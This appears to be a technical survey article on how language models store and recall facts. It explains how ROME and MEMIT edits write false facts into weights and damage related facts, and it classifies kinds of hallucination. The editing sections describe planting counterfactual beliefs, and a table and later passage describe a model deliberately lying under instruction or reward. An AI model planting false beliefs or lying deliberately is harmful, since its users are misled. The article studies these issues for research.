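Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first computes the key, k*, by running the name through the model after each of 50 short pieces of random text and averaging the results at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.

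Finally, ROME changes W so that k* produces v*, while keeping the outputs for other keys as close as possible to what they were. This problem has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is a covariance matrix. It records how strongly the keys for ordinary text (a sample of Wikipedia) point in each direction and how the directions vary together. The addition is "rank-one", meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, so it can only shift the layer's outputs along one line.

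In a test with 10,000 factual statements, GPT-2 gave the intended answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after editing with ROME. But fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence for the theory behind ROME. The check for side effects used one unrelated statement per edit, which could easily miss damage to facts about a similar subject.

### How far an edit spreads

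The same formula gives the effect on any other subject. If that subject's key is kⱼ, its output changes by

new Wkⱼ − Wkⱼ = p × (v* − Wk*)

p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Editing a fact about one subject also changes the model's output for another subject. The other subject's output changes in the same way as the edited subject's, scaled by p, which measures how similar the two subjects' keys are after allowing for C. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this result in *Knowledge in Superposition* and extended it to long series of edits.

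In the simplest case, both keys have length 1, C is the identity matrix (so it has no effect), and the keys have a similarity of 0.6. Then p is 0.6 ÷ 1, so 60% of the change carries over. Suppose the edit raises the support for "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle by 10 points. If later layers pass the change on in proportion, the edit also raises the support for "Paris" as the location of the other subject, say the Colosseum, by 6 points. If "Rome" was 8 points ahead, the model still answers "Rome", but its lead falls to 2 points, so the edit has weakened that fact without causing a visible error. If "Rome" was 5 points ahead, the model now answers "Paris".

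C reduces the spread along directions that many keys share. Take the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), which also have a similarity of 0.6, all of it from the second direction. If C gives the second direction four times the weight of the first, an edit to the first key carries over by

p = (0.6 ÷ 4) ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.21

or 21% instead of 60%. Only if p is exactly zero does the edit leave the other subject's output untouched.

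### Several facts about one subject

The prompts "James plays for" and "James is a citizen of" produce the same vector at "James", because their wording differs only after the name. They therefore have the same key, so p is 1, and an edit to James's team has its full effect on the layer's output when the prompt is about his citizenship. The model will still get the citizenship right if the new value happens to preserve it, but ROME protects only what the model predicts after "James is a", which may have little to do with citizenship.

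The layer's matrix can map a key to only one value, so a second edit to James replaces the value from the first. Making both edits at once doesn't avoid the problem, because the best available compromise is a value between the two.

Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) studied this failure in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. CounterFact, a standard collection of false facts for editing experiments, averages only 1.1 edits per subject, so it could hardly reveal the problem. The researchers built a collection of 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, covering 43 relations. For example, three edits to the film *Double Xposure* change its location from China to Głogów County, its year from 2012 to 1910, and its length from 6,300 to 7,200 seconds. All three prompts begin with the film's name.

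Researchers applied six editing methods to GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, and compared editing several facts about one subject with editing the same number of facts about different subjects. They repeated each test 30 times with different facts. Their score combined how often an edit worked in its original wording, how often it worked in a new wording, and how often neighbouring facts stayed unchanged.

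ROME and two methods that build on it, MEMIT and PMET, scored substantially lower when the edits shared a subject. (MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can make many edits at once.) Fine-tuning and the two remaining methods showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

The researchers tested whether later edits damaged earlier ones by comparing sequences in which the first and last edits shared a subject with sequences in which they didn't. The first edit scored much lower when the subject was shared. In a further test with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two edits to the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the subjects differed.

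The explanation fits both the formula and the measurements, at least for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But what it explains is partly specific to the editing methods. ROME optimizes a value mainly to get one fact right. Ordinary training also has to fit many facts about James into what the layers add at his name, but it goes over those facts repeatedly and can reach a value that gives correct answers to several questions.

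### Damage to facts nobody edited

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for wider damage from knowledge editing by making pairs of edits that concern the same fact and measuring how much the probability of older facts fell (*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*).

In the simplest pair, the second edit changes the same fact again, so the answer from the first edit should become much less likely. In a reversed pair, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The model should then stop linking Marie to Jacques. A third kind of pair changes the language of *Hamlet* to French and then Shakespeare's language to German. Here the researchers also checked the fact that links the two subjects, that *Hamlet* is one of Shakespeare's notable works, which neither edit should affect. These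 are the falls in probability for GPT-J:

| | ROME | MEMIT | MEND | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer, after a second edit to the same fact | 94.3% | 88.9% | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Old answer, after an edit to the reversed fact | 0.1% | −1.2% | 60.7% | 97.2% |
| Linking fact, which should stay the same | 81.0% | 64.5% | 43.0% | 90.0% |

MEND uses a small additional network to turn the changes from fine-tuning into a more targeted edit.

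ROME overwrote the old answer almost completely when both edits used the same subject, but left it almost unchanged when the second edit used the other spouse's name. The formula predicts this, because the keys at "Marie" and "Jacques" are probably quite different. As a result, the edited model can hold two contradictory statements.

The last row is the clearest case of interference. The edits weren't meant to change who wrote *Hamlet*, but the probability of that fact fell sharply. Fine-tuning caused the largest drop, so the interference isn't just a side effect of ROME's choice of key.

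Li and colleagues also tested whether undoing an edit repairs the model. They chose questions with several right answers, such as which awards the writer Uri Avnery received, changed one answer to something false, and then changed it back. When they used ROME to edit GPT-J, the restored answer was nearly always more likely than the false one. But 67% of the other right answers were less likely than in the original model, and this rose to 79% in a harder set whose answers were less closely related in meaning.

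Those percentages may overstate the damage. They count a tiny fall in an answer's probability as much as a large one, and random changes alone would lower the probability of about half of the answers. Probabilities also have to add up to one, so a method that makes the restored answer more likely must make other answers less likely. When the researchers edited several right answers together, MEMIT's figures fell from 57% to 2% on the easier set and from 72% to 4% on the harder one. However, the edits succeeded less often, down from almost 100% to 94% and 80%.

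### Changes that ought to spread

Some edits should also change other facts. If an edit gives someone a new mother, the model should also change its answer about that person's maternal grandmother. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, they tested both facts that should change and facts that shouldn't, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce ripple effects. *RIPPLECOT* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, reports that models did worst on two-step questions like the one about the grandmother.

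Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. This suggests that the models could infer at least some of the fact's consequences, and that editing the weights didn't put the fact where they could use it.

It isn't always clear what else an edit should change, though. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, give the example of an edit that makes Reggie Miller the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 instead of Michael Jordan. That could mean the Chicago Bulls never reached the finals, or that Miller played for them. A test can count an unexpected answer as interference only if there is a definite correct answer.

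Later work has tried to explain unwanted ripples by the geometry of the model's vectors. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that they come mainly from correlations between vectors, which needn't match the relationships people see between facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes another measure, GradSim, which compares the changes training would make for the edited fact with those it would make for a related one.

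### Facts in superposition

Edits wouldn't interfere if every subject's key were at right angles to all the others, after allowing for C, because p would be zero for every pair. But a three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, so a network that needs to represent six things in it has to use directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. With thousands of dimensions, a network can fit in far more directions than dimensions and still keep most overlaps small.

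Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They took keys for 128 subjects from CounterFact and calculated p for every pair. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that weren't, and a few were very large.

In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. According to the formula, an edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French. In GPT-J's first layer, p was also 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which are products of rival companies.

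Such pairs may overlap because their names end in the same token, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the facts about them are closely related. GPT-J runs the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the vector for the name's last token, before attention has added anything from the rest of the name. "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" probably end in the same token, and so do the two software versions. Their keys in that layer would then be identical whatever the model had learned about them. Later layers can separate the names, though Hu and colleagues found other overlapping pairs there.

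They also conclude that larger models keep facts further apart, because the overlaps had higher kurtosis in larger models of the same family. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie very far from it. It describes a distribution's shape, not its width, so doubling every overlap would leave it unchanged. The comparison between families also fits their interpretation poorly, because Llama-2 has more superposition than Pythia by this measure, yet it correctly completed twice the share of Yu and colleagues' factual sentences.

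Interference can build up over many edits. If Δⱼ is the total change to subject j's output after n edits, then

Δⱼ = p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

where each δ is the change that one edit makes to its own subject's output, and each p is that edit's overlap with subject j. Hu and colleagues argue that the total grows in proportion to the number of edits. That would happen if the terms all pushed the same way. If 1,000 edits each had an overlap of 0.02 and a change of size 1, the total would be 20, enough to swamp the original fact. If the terms pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.6. ROME and MEMIT do badly damage models after dozens or hundreds of edits, so the cancellation is evidently far from complete, or something else is going wrong as well.

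### When an edit distorts a whole set of facts

Nishi and colleagues studied interference in a small two-layer transformer whose facts they controlled completely. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three circular orders and trained the model on facts about which entities were one to four places apart in either direction. The model recalled 94% to 99% of these facts. Its vectors for the entities formed a ring, as larger models' vectors for the months of the year do.

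They then used ROME to change one fact at a time. If entity 2 follows entity 1, for example, an edit might put entity 3 there instead, which is a distance of one place. To measure the distortion, they calculated the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after each edit:

distortion = ‖distances after − distances before‖ ÷ ‖distances before‖

The figures below are averages for the relations that the method was trying to protect.

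| Distance between old and new answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 places | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 places | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 places | −75.4 | 27.3 |

A single false fact could ruin most of what the model had learned. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Among these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

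The researchers varied the distance deliberately, which is better evidence of cause than the correlation alone. They don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the errors. They think edits do so much damage because facts share parameters and have overlapping directions, so moving one entity also moves others.

Changing an ordinary fact about a person, such as Brenda Johnston's birthplace, is unlikely to cause this much disruption because it contradicts very little. In the ring, each fact follows from many others, and a false one contradicts all of them.

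The researchers did find a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as "August comes eight months after January." As they increased the error in these statements from one month to three, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually declined.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact is?

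Meng and colleagues used the average results of causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, Hase and his co-authors compared the tracing effect in each of nine layers with how well a ROME edit worked in that layer.

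The strength of a fact's tracing effect had no useful relationship to how well edits worked. In layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

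This may partly be a ceiling effect, since ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject's name, a task that closely copies the tracing experiment.

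Hase and his co-authors don't dismiss tracing, which helped to show that the last token of the subject's name matters. ROME does work better at that token than at others. They think tracing and editing show different things. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model runs, while an edit in one layer may be able to override what several other layers add.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. They found a case in which edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model, and concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the location holds the edited behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tested ROME in many layers, partly because tracing may not identify the best one.

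This dispute limits what we can learn from interference between edits. If an edit to one subject spreads to another, the two subjects' keys must be similar in the edited layer. But the model may normally retrieve both facts from other layers, where the keys are less similar.

### From edits to natural mistakes

The editing experiments are good evidence that facts share storage and that changing one can disturb another, but they can't show how often this causes mistakes in an unedited model. An edit makes a large change to the model in one step, usually towards a false answer, without using the rest of its training text. Li and colleagues' 81% measures the damage after such a change, not how many of GPT-J's ordinary errors come from interference.

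Still, ordinary training spreads changes in a similar way. In its simplest form, one training step on a fact with key k changes the matrix by −ηgkᵀ, where η is the size of the step and g is the direction in which the output would have to move to make the loss larger. The output for another key then changes by

−ηg(k · kⱼ)

For keys of length 1 with a similarity of 0.6, 60% of the change carries over, as in the toy case for ROME, and there is no C to reduce it. Unlike in ROME, training continues after the change, so later steps can repair the disturbed fact if it appears again. A fact that appears only once may never be repaired, which could be one reason models forget rare facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw this kind of damage in their small model, whose MLP layers lost old associations when it learned about new people.

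Two recent pieces of theory describe how a memory could make such mistakes without any editing. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) studies a mathematical memory that settles into stable states. Some of these states are stored patterns, but when stored patterns interfere, the memory can also settle into a state that resembles a meaningful combination of them and matches none. The paper compares these combined states to hallucinations. The analogy fits mixed-fact errors well, but the paper doesn't test it in language models.

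*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a memory of limited size used to judge whether statements are facts. If the facts follow no pattern and make up a tiny share of all plausible statements, the memory tends to accept many false statements. By a standard result in computer science, a memory that accepts every stored fact and a share ε of everything else needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it would accept about one false statement in 1,000. If each person could have been born in any of 800 cities, it would still accept nearly one wrong birthplace per person on average. This could explain why a model gives a false answer with confidence, but not why the answer is so often true of a related subject.

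Researchers could look for natural interference more directly. They could take an unedited model's wrong answers, calculate p between each subject's key and the keys of many other subjects, and check whether the wrong answers tend to be true of the subjects with the highest overlap. They would have to allow for common answers, since "London" is right for many people, and for names that share a last token. They would also have to repeat the test in several layers, because tracing doesn't reliably identify the right one.

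## How do these errors differ from other wrong answers?

Wrong answers about a subject can have causes other than a missing or mixed-up fact. A model can also contradict a document in its prompt, repeat a common misconception, or give an outdated answer. The table compares eight kinds of error. Some tests in the last column need only a few more questions, while others need access to the model's internals.

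| Error | Example | Is the right fact in the parameters? | A test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland." | No, as far as anyone can tell | The right answer never appears in many samples, and the model's vectors don't favour it over decoys |
| Mixed fact | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." | Often | The wrong answer is true of something related, and changes if researchers block the name or remove the misleading condition |
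| Contradicting a supplied document | An article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine, and the summary has them rejecting it | It doesn't matter, because the document states it | Compare the answer with the document |
| Repeating a common falsehood | "People use only 10% of their brains." | Often, alongside the falsehood | The training text repeats the falsehood, and the model corrects it when asked what the evidence shows |
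| Giving an outdated fact | "Elizabeth II is the British monarch." | Only if the training text is recent enough | The answer was true at an earlier date |
| Failing to combine known facts | A model can name a film's director and that director's birthplace, but can't give the birthplace when the question names only the film | The parts are, but the combination may not be | Ask for each step separately |
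| Failing to express a known fact | A model names BMW as the maker of a Volvo bus, although a probe on its vectors ranks Volvo first | Yes | The right answer comes out under another prompt, or ranks first inside |
| Stating a known falsehood on purpose | A model with instructions to play a liar gives Rome as the capital of France | Yes | The answer becomes right when the instruction or reward for lying is gone |

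Failure to express a known fact is the hardest of these errors to tell apart from a missing fact, because both can produce the same wrong answer.

### Errors about facts the model has just given correctly

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors caused by ignorance from errors a model makes despite knowing the fact. They asked three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each trivia question six times, always after three solved examples. They took the model's most likely answer once and sampled with some randomness the other five times. They attributed the error to ignorance if none of the six attempts contained the right answer, counted the fact as known if all six did, and set aside everything in between.

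They then asked the known questions again with four other prompts. The first only told the model to be factual and precise. The second made a polite request in the voice of an invented character. The third told a misspelled story about a weak student, Bob, who needs only half marks to pass a test. The fourth put three questions with false answers before the real one. These are the shares of known questions that the models now got wrong:

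| Prompt | TriviaQA, range over the three models | Natural Questions, range over the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Be factual | 4.0% to 5.3% | 8.2% to 11.9% |
| Invented character | 4.1% to 5.9% | 9.0% to 12.6% |
| Bob's test | 4.2% to 6.4% | 9.0% to 13.9% |
| Three false answers first | 10.6% to 18.3% | 15.7% to 23.5% |

For example, Llama first gave the expected answer for Greenland's national animal, the polar bear, but switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to be factual.

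A request for accuracy seems unlikely to cause many errors by itself. The first three prompts came with one solved example instead of three, which may explain some of the change. The researchers also checked answers by exact match, so a right answer worded differently could count as an error. The filters they later added for synonyms and similar problems removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors, though these filters were deliberately strict.

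If errors on known facts and errors from ignorance are distinct, they should respond differently to the same treatment. The researchers added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but only 1% to 3% of those from ignorance. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the known facts were chosen as ones the model usually gets right, so almost any change of prompt would correct some of those errors. The result does show that better prompting corrects almost none of the errors from ignorance.

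The models' vectors also partly reflected the distinction. A linear classifier used them to sort answers into correct answers, errors on known facts and errors from ignorance. Its accuracy was around 50% with the three milder prompts and 60% to 70% with the false answers, compared with 33% for guessing.

Which questions fall into each group depends heavily on the model. Overlap here is the number of questions on both models' lists divided by the number on either. The lists of known facts overlapped by about 80% on TriviaQA and 60% on Natural Questions. Among the facts that both models knew, the lists of errors overlapped by only 10% to 36%. So questions labelled "known but answered wrongly" for one model poorly predict which known facts another model will get wrong.

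### Confident errors about known facts

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are uncertain when they get a known fact wrong. It used the same six-attempt check and two prompts, Bob's test and a new one in which a child asks for help with a school project. It measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups.

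The cutoff for each measure of certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts still counted as certain. With the child's prompt, the cutoff for Mistral-7B was a fairly low probability of 0.5, and about 20% of its errors met it. In the version of Mistral tuned to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Errors from Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters had the same certainty as those from the 9-billion version, or slightly higher.

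Some errors will pass any confidence cutoff by chance, so the researchers checked whether the same errors passed under both prompts. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, measuring confidence by probability, the two lists of confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random samples of its errors. The weakest result was 7% compared with 3%, for Llama on Natural Questions with semantic entropy. Chance alone probably can't explain either result, but the second effect is small.

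The 10% to 40% figure is a share of errors. For example, if a model gets 6% of the questions whose answers it knows wrong, and is confident in a fifth of those errors, it makes confident errors on 1.2% of the facts it knows. That share is small, but a system that declines to answer only when certainty is low would catch none of these errors.

The story about Bob's test says that he is the weaker student and "will try his best", so a wrong answer may accurately predict what Bob would write. In that case, a confident error could be closer to playing a part than to failing to recall a fact. Confident errors also appeared with the child's prompt, where this explanation is less plausible because the child is asking the question rather than answering it.

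### Facts a model ranks first and never gives

Six wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. If each sample had a 1% chance of containing the right answer, all six would miss it about 94% of the time, but 1,000 samples would almost certainly include it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did draw 1,000 samples per question, and they also changed what counts as knowing. They took every pairing of a right answer with a plausible wrong one and defined

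K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model scores "Paris" above "London" and "Rome" but below "Lyon" as the capital of France. It ranks the right answer higher in two of the three pairs, so K is about 0.67. If K is 1, the model ranks the right answer above every wrong one, which the researchers call full knowledge.

The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, either for the answer itself or for the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that reads the model's vectors for a question together with a proposed answer. The researchers call knowledge "hidden" if the internal score gives a higher K than any external one.

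Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B were tested on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal score was higher for all three models on all four relations, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so models of similar size differ a lot in how much they encode but don't express.

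In 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. By this measure, the model had some knowledge of the answer in about one in six (9 ÷ 56) of the questions it got wrong on all 1,000 attempts.

One example combines a hidden fact with a mixed-up name. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never produced the fuller answer "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

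Some of the 9% could be luck. If each question had 20 distinct wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the added answer first in one of every 21 cases, or about 2.7% of all questions (56% ÷ 21). With more candidates, the figure would be lower. The probe's training also makes the result more believable. Its examples of right answers were ones the model gave readily, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked the added one low.

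These results mean that whether a fact counts as "missing" depends on the test. We could check whether a model gives Brenda Johnston's birthplace at the first attempt, whether it does so in 1,000 attempts, whether its vectors favour the right city over others, or whether it can complete the original web page that states the fact. Calderon and colleagues used a version of the last test, which a fact might well pass after failing the other three. Because a better test can always reveal a supposedly missing fact, no test of the model alone can prove that a fact is absent, except where researchers control the training text, as with people they have invented.

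### Facts available in one direction

In one such case, which researchers call the reversal curse, a model that has learned a fact in one order often can't produce it in the other. For example, it may give the name of the Manchester club where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to give the band's name when asked who played their first gig at that club.

The account of recall in the earlier experiments suggests why. If the training text always puts the band first, the model learns to add the club's name to the vector at "Oasis". The club's name is a different key, so the model need not learn to add "Oasis" there. Edits also work mostly in one direction. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used ROME to change the model's answer about Jacques's wife, its answer about Marie's husband hardly changed.

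In the largest models, the reversal curse seems to make recall harder rather than prevent it. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 still recalled most of its stored facts when the question reversed the order, perhaps because the web states many of these facts in both orders.

A fact that a model can recall in only one direction is stored for one question and missing for another. This makes hidden knowledge harder to interpret. The probe in *Inside-Out* received the question and the proposed answer together, so it could use an association stored with either the subject or the answer. It may have ranked "Volvo Buses" first because the model adds something about the B58 when it processes the maker's name, even if it adds too little about the maker when it processes "B58". The hidden fact would then be a reversed one, and no amount of sampling from the question would reliably produce it.

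### Errors against a supplied text

When the prompt contains the answer, a missing fact can't explain a model's error. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Llama-2-7B 5,000 questions about films. Each question came with about 20 database statements in the form "Conspiracy release_year 2001", including the ones that led to the answer. Judging by the rates they report, the model still got roughly one in nine wrong.

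They took two measurements. One was how much more attention the answer paid to the statements linking the question to the right answer than to everything else. The other was grounding, meaning how similar the vectors behind the answer were to the model's own vectors for the supplied statements. They split the answers at the middle value of each. These are the error rates for questions that need one statement and for questions that need two:

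| Attention to the linking statements | Grounding | One statement | Two statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |

The researchers conclude that, in these errors, attention concentrates on a shortcut and the model fails to incorporate the supplied knowledge, relying on its parameters instead. The table only partly supports this. The error rate was lowest when attention to the linking statements was low and grounding was high. But when grounding was low, high attention to those statements went with fewer errors on the easier questions and three times as many on the harder ones. Calling the linking statements a shortcut is also strange, since they contain the answer to the easier questions.

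Neither measurement alone is a good predictor of whether an answer is correct. The correlation with correctness was 0.15 for grounding and −0.05 for attention, so grounding accounts for about 2% of the variation. On questions about tables, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time in all four groups. The researchers describe their work as observational. To confirm that a wrong answer came from the model's parameters, they would have to ask the question without the statements and see whether the model gave the same answer.

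Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) had better control over what the model had learned. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, they taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities. They stored the codes in a small set of added weights and kept the original weights fixed. They could then ask for a code the model had learned, ask about an entity it had never encountered, or put a different code in the prompt and see which of the two it gave.

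In one account, a learned fact is like a basin, a region that draws in nearby vectors. When the prompt conflicts with a stored fact, the fact pulls the model's vector towards its basin while the prompt pulls it elsewhere. When the entity is unknown, there is no basin for the vector to settle in. This distinguishes two errors that can look identical in the output, because the model answers with a definite code in both cases.

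When the code in the prompt conflicted with the one the model had learned, its answer depended on how it had been trained. If it had learned the codes in a single wording, it always gave the code in the prompt. If it had learned them in 53 wordings, with the added weights in the MLP layers, it recalled them reliably but could no longer read a code from the prompt at all. In a conflict, this second model got the first digit of the learned code right about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit, while the probabilities of its digits looked no less certain. The result was apparently often a code that matched neither source.

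To tell the cases apart, the researchers measured the distance from the model's vector to the centre of the nearest basin just before the model produced the first digit. The distance was under 32 for known entities and over 104 for unknown ones. In conflicts it was 102, almost as far as for unknown entities, even though the nearest basin was the right one in 96% of them. Distance is therefore a good way to identify unknown entities but a poor way to identify conflicts. The researchers expected this because a conflict develops over several digits and they measured only at the start.

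"No basin" is not fully accurate for unknown entities, because in a sample of 60, the vector ended up in another entity's basin 31 times. These are all missing-fact errors by construction, but 30% to 37% of the invented codes belonged to other, real entities. That is 17 to 21 times the rate expected by chance, since only 1,586 of the 90,000 possible codes were in use. Only about 16% of those matches belonged to the nearest entity, so most probably reflect a general tendency to produce familiar codes rather than confusion between two particular entities.

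### Falsehoods, old facts and missing steps

A common falsehood differs from a mixed fact because somebody wrote it down. Few pages claim that Obama was born in Chicago, so a model that gives this answer has to assemble it. Plenty of pages claim that people use 10% of their brains, and a model that repeats this has learned its training text faithfully. Many of the pages that correct the myth are in the training text too, which is why a different wording can bring out the right answer. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports a matching difference inside models: questions about misconceptions produce several competing states, each with high confidence, while simple factual questions produce one. (Its basins are regions that lead to wrong answers, whereas those of Liang and colleagues hold learned facts.)

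An outdated answer was once right. The new fact is missing if the change came after the training text ended, but if the change came shortly before, the new fact may be present and heavily outnumbered. For example, if 500 documents name Elizabeth II as the monarch and five name Charles III, the word "now" in a question may not be enough to make the model answer Charles III. Answering Elizabeth II would then be both an outdated error and an overshadowed one.

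A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to combine facts, which takes a step beyond recalling each one. To find the birthplace of a film's director, it has to retrieve the director's name and then use that name to retrieve a city. If the lookup happens in the lower and middle layers, the name may emerge too late for those layers to use it. Writing the name first would let the model pass through those layers again with the name available. This explanation is a reasonable inference from the recall experiments, though models can sometimes skip the middle step if the film and the city often appear together. That shortcut can also supply the wrong city, which would look like a mixed-up fact.

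Deliberate falsehood is the only kind of wrong answer defined by its purpose. The clearest evidence for it is that the model gives the false answer because of an instruction or reward, and can still give the right answer without one. A model that gives wrong answers as Bob fits that description fairly well, although nobody asked it to lie.

### Why classifications disagree

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes two surveys that classify these errors by different criteria. One separates answers that contradict a source from fabrications that nobody can verify. The other sorts errors by cause into gaps in knowledge, outdated knowledge and failures of reasoning. This second scheme has no category for inventing a figure that a supplied document doesn't contain.

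*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", as the first survey does, but defines an extrinsic error as one that conflicts with the training data or with reality. "Obama was born in Chicago" is extrinsic by that definition. It is hard to classify under the first survey's definitions, because there is no source to contradict and anyone can look up the answer. Cossio also lists overshadowing, outdated data and failed extraction as separate causes, and amalgamated answers as a type of output. Naming Kim Jong Un as a North Korean singer could reasonably go under three of these headings.

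Better definitions wouldn't remove the problem, because the tests can classify the same error differently, as they do for the Volvo B58. Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of 1.2%, so the six-attempt check would most likely have found that the model didn't know the answer. Blocking the name "B58" would probably have changed the answer, which would make the error a mixed-fact error. The probe ranked the right answer first, which makes it a known fact that the model failed to express. A statement that a model "didn't know" something is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which test they used.

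## Can missing and mixed facts be detected and corrected?

If a model holds no usable fact about Brenda Johnston's birthplace, it can decline the question or search for the answer, or a developer can train the fact in. Declining is a poor response to the question about Obama, because the model may well have stored "Honolulu" and given "Chicago" anyway. Better remedies are to strengthen the neglected part of the question, compare "Chicago" with other candidates, or check it against a source. A system therefore has to detect that an answer is wrong, and ideally identify which fault produced it, before choosing a remedy.

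### Asking the same question ten times

A developer can ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Semantic entropy puts a number on this disagreement:

H = − Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers with each meaning. These are invented results for three questions:

| Question | Ten sampled answers | H |
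|---|---|---|
| Where was Brenda Johnston born? (missing fact) | Portland 3, Cleveland 2, and five other cities once each | 1.83 |
| Where was Barack Obama born? (mixed fact) | Chicago 10 | 0 |
| Where was Dante born? (right answer) | Florence 8, Rome 1, Siena 1 | 0.64 |

A cutoff of 1 catches the guess about Johnston but passes "Chicago", the wrong answer about Obama. A lower cutoff would reject the right answer about Dante and still pass "Chicago". A check for low confidence would also miss this error, because an association strong enough to produce "Chicago" ten times out of ten also gives it a high probability.

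Sampling temperature affects how stable an error looks. In the earlier invented example of how scores add up, "Chicago" had a probability of 77%, so ten samples would all be "Chicago" only about 7% of the time. But researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every score before the model turns them into probabilities. The probability of "Chicago" then rises to 97%, and all ten samples would be "Chicago" about 73% of the time.

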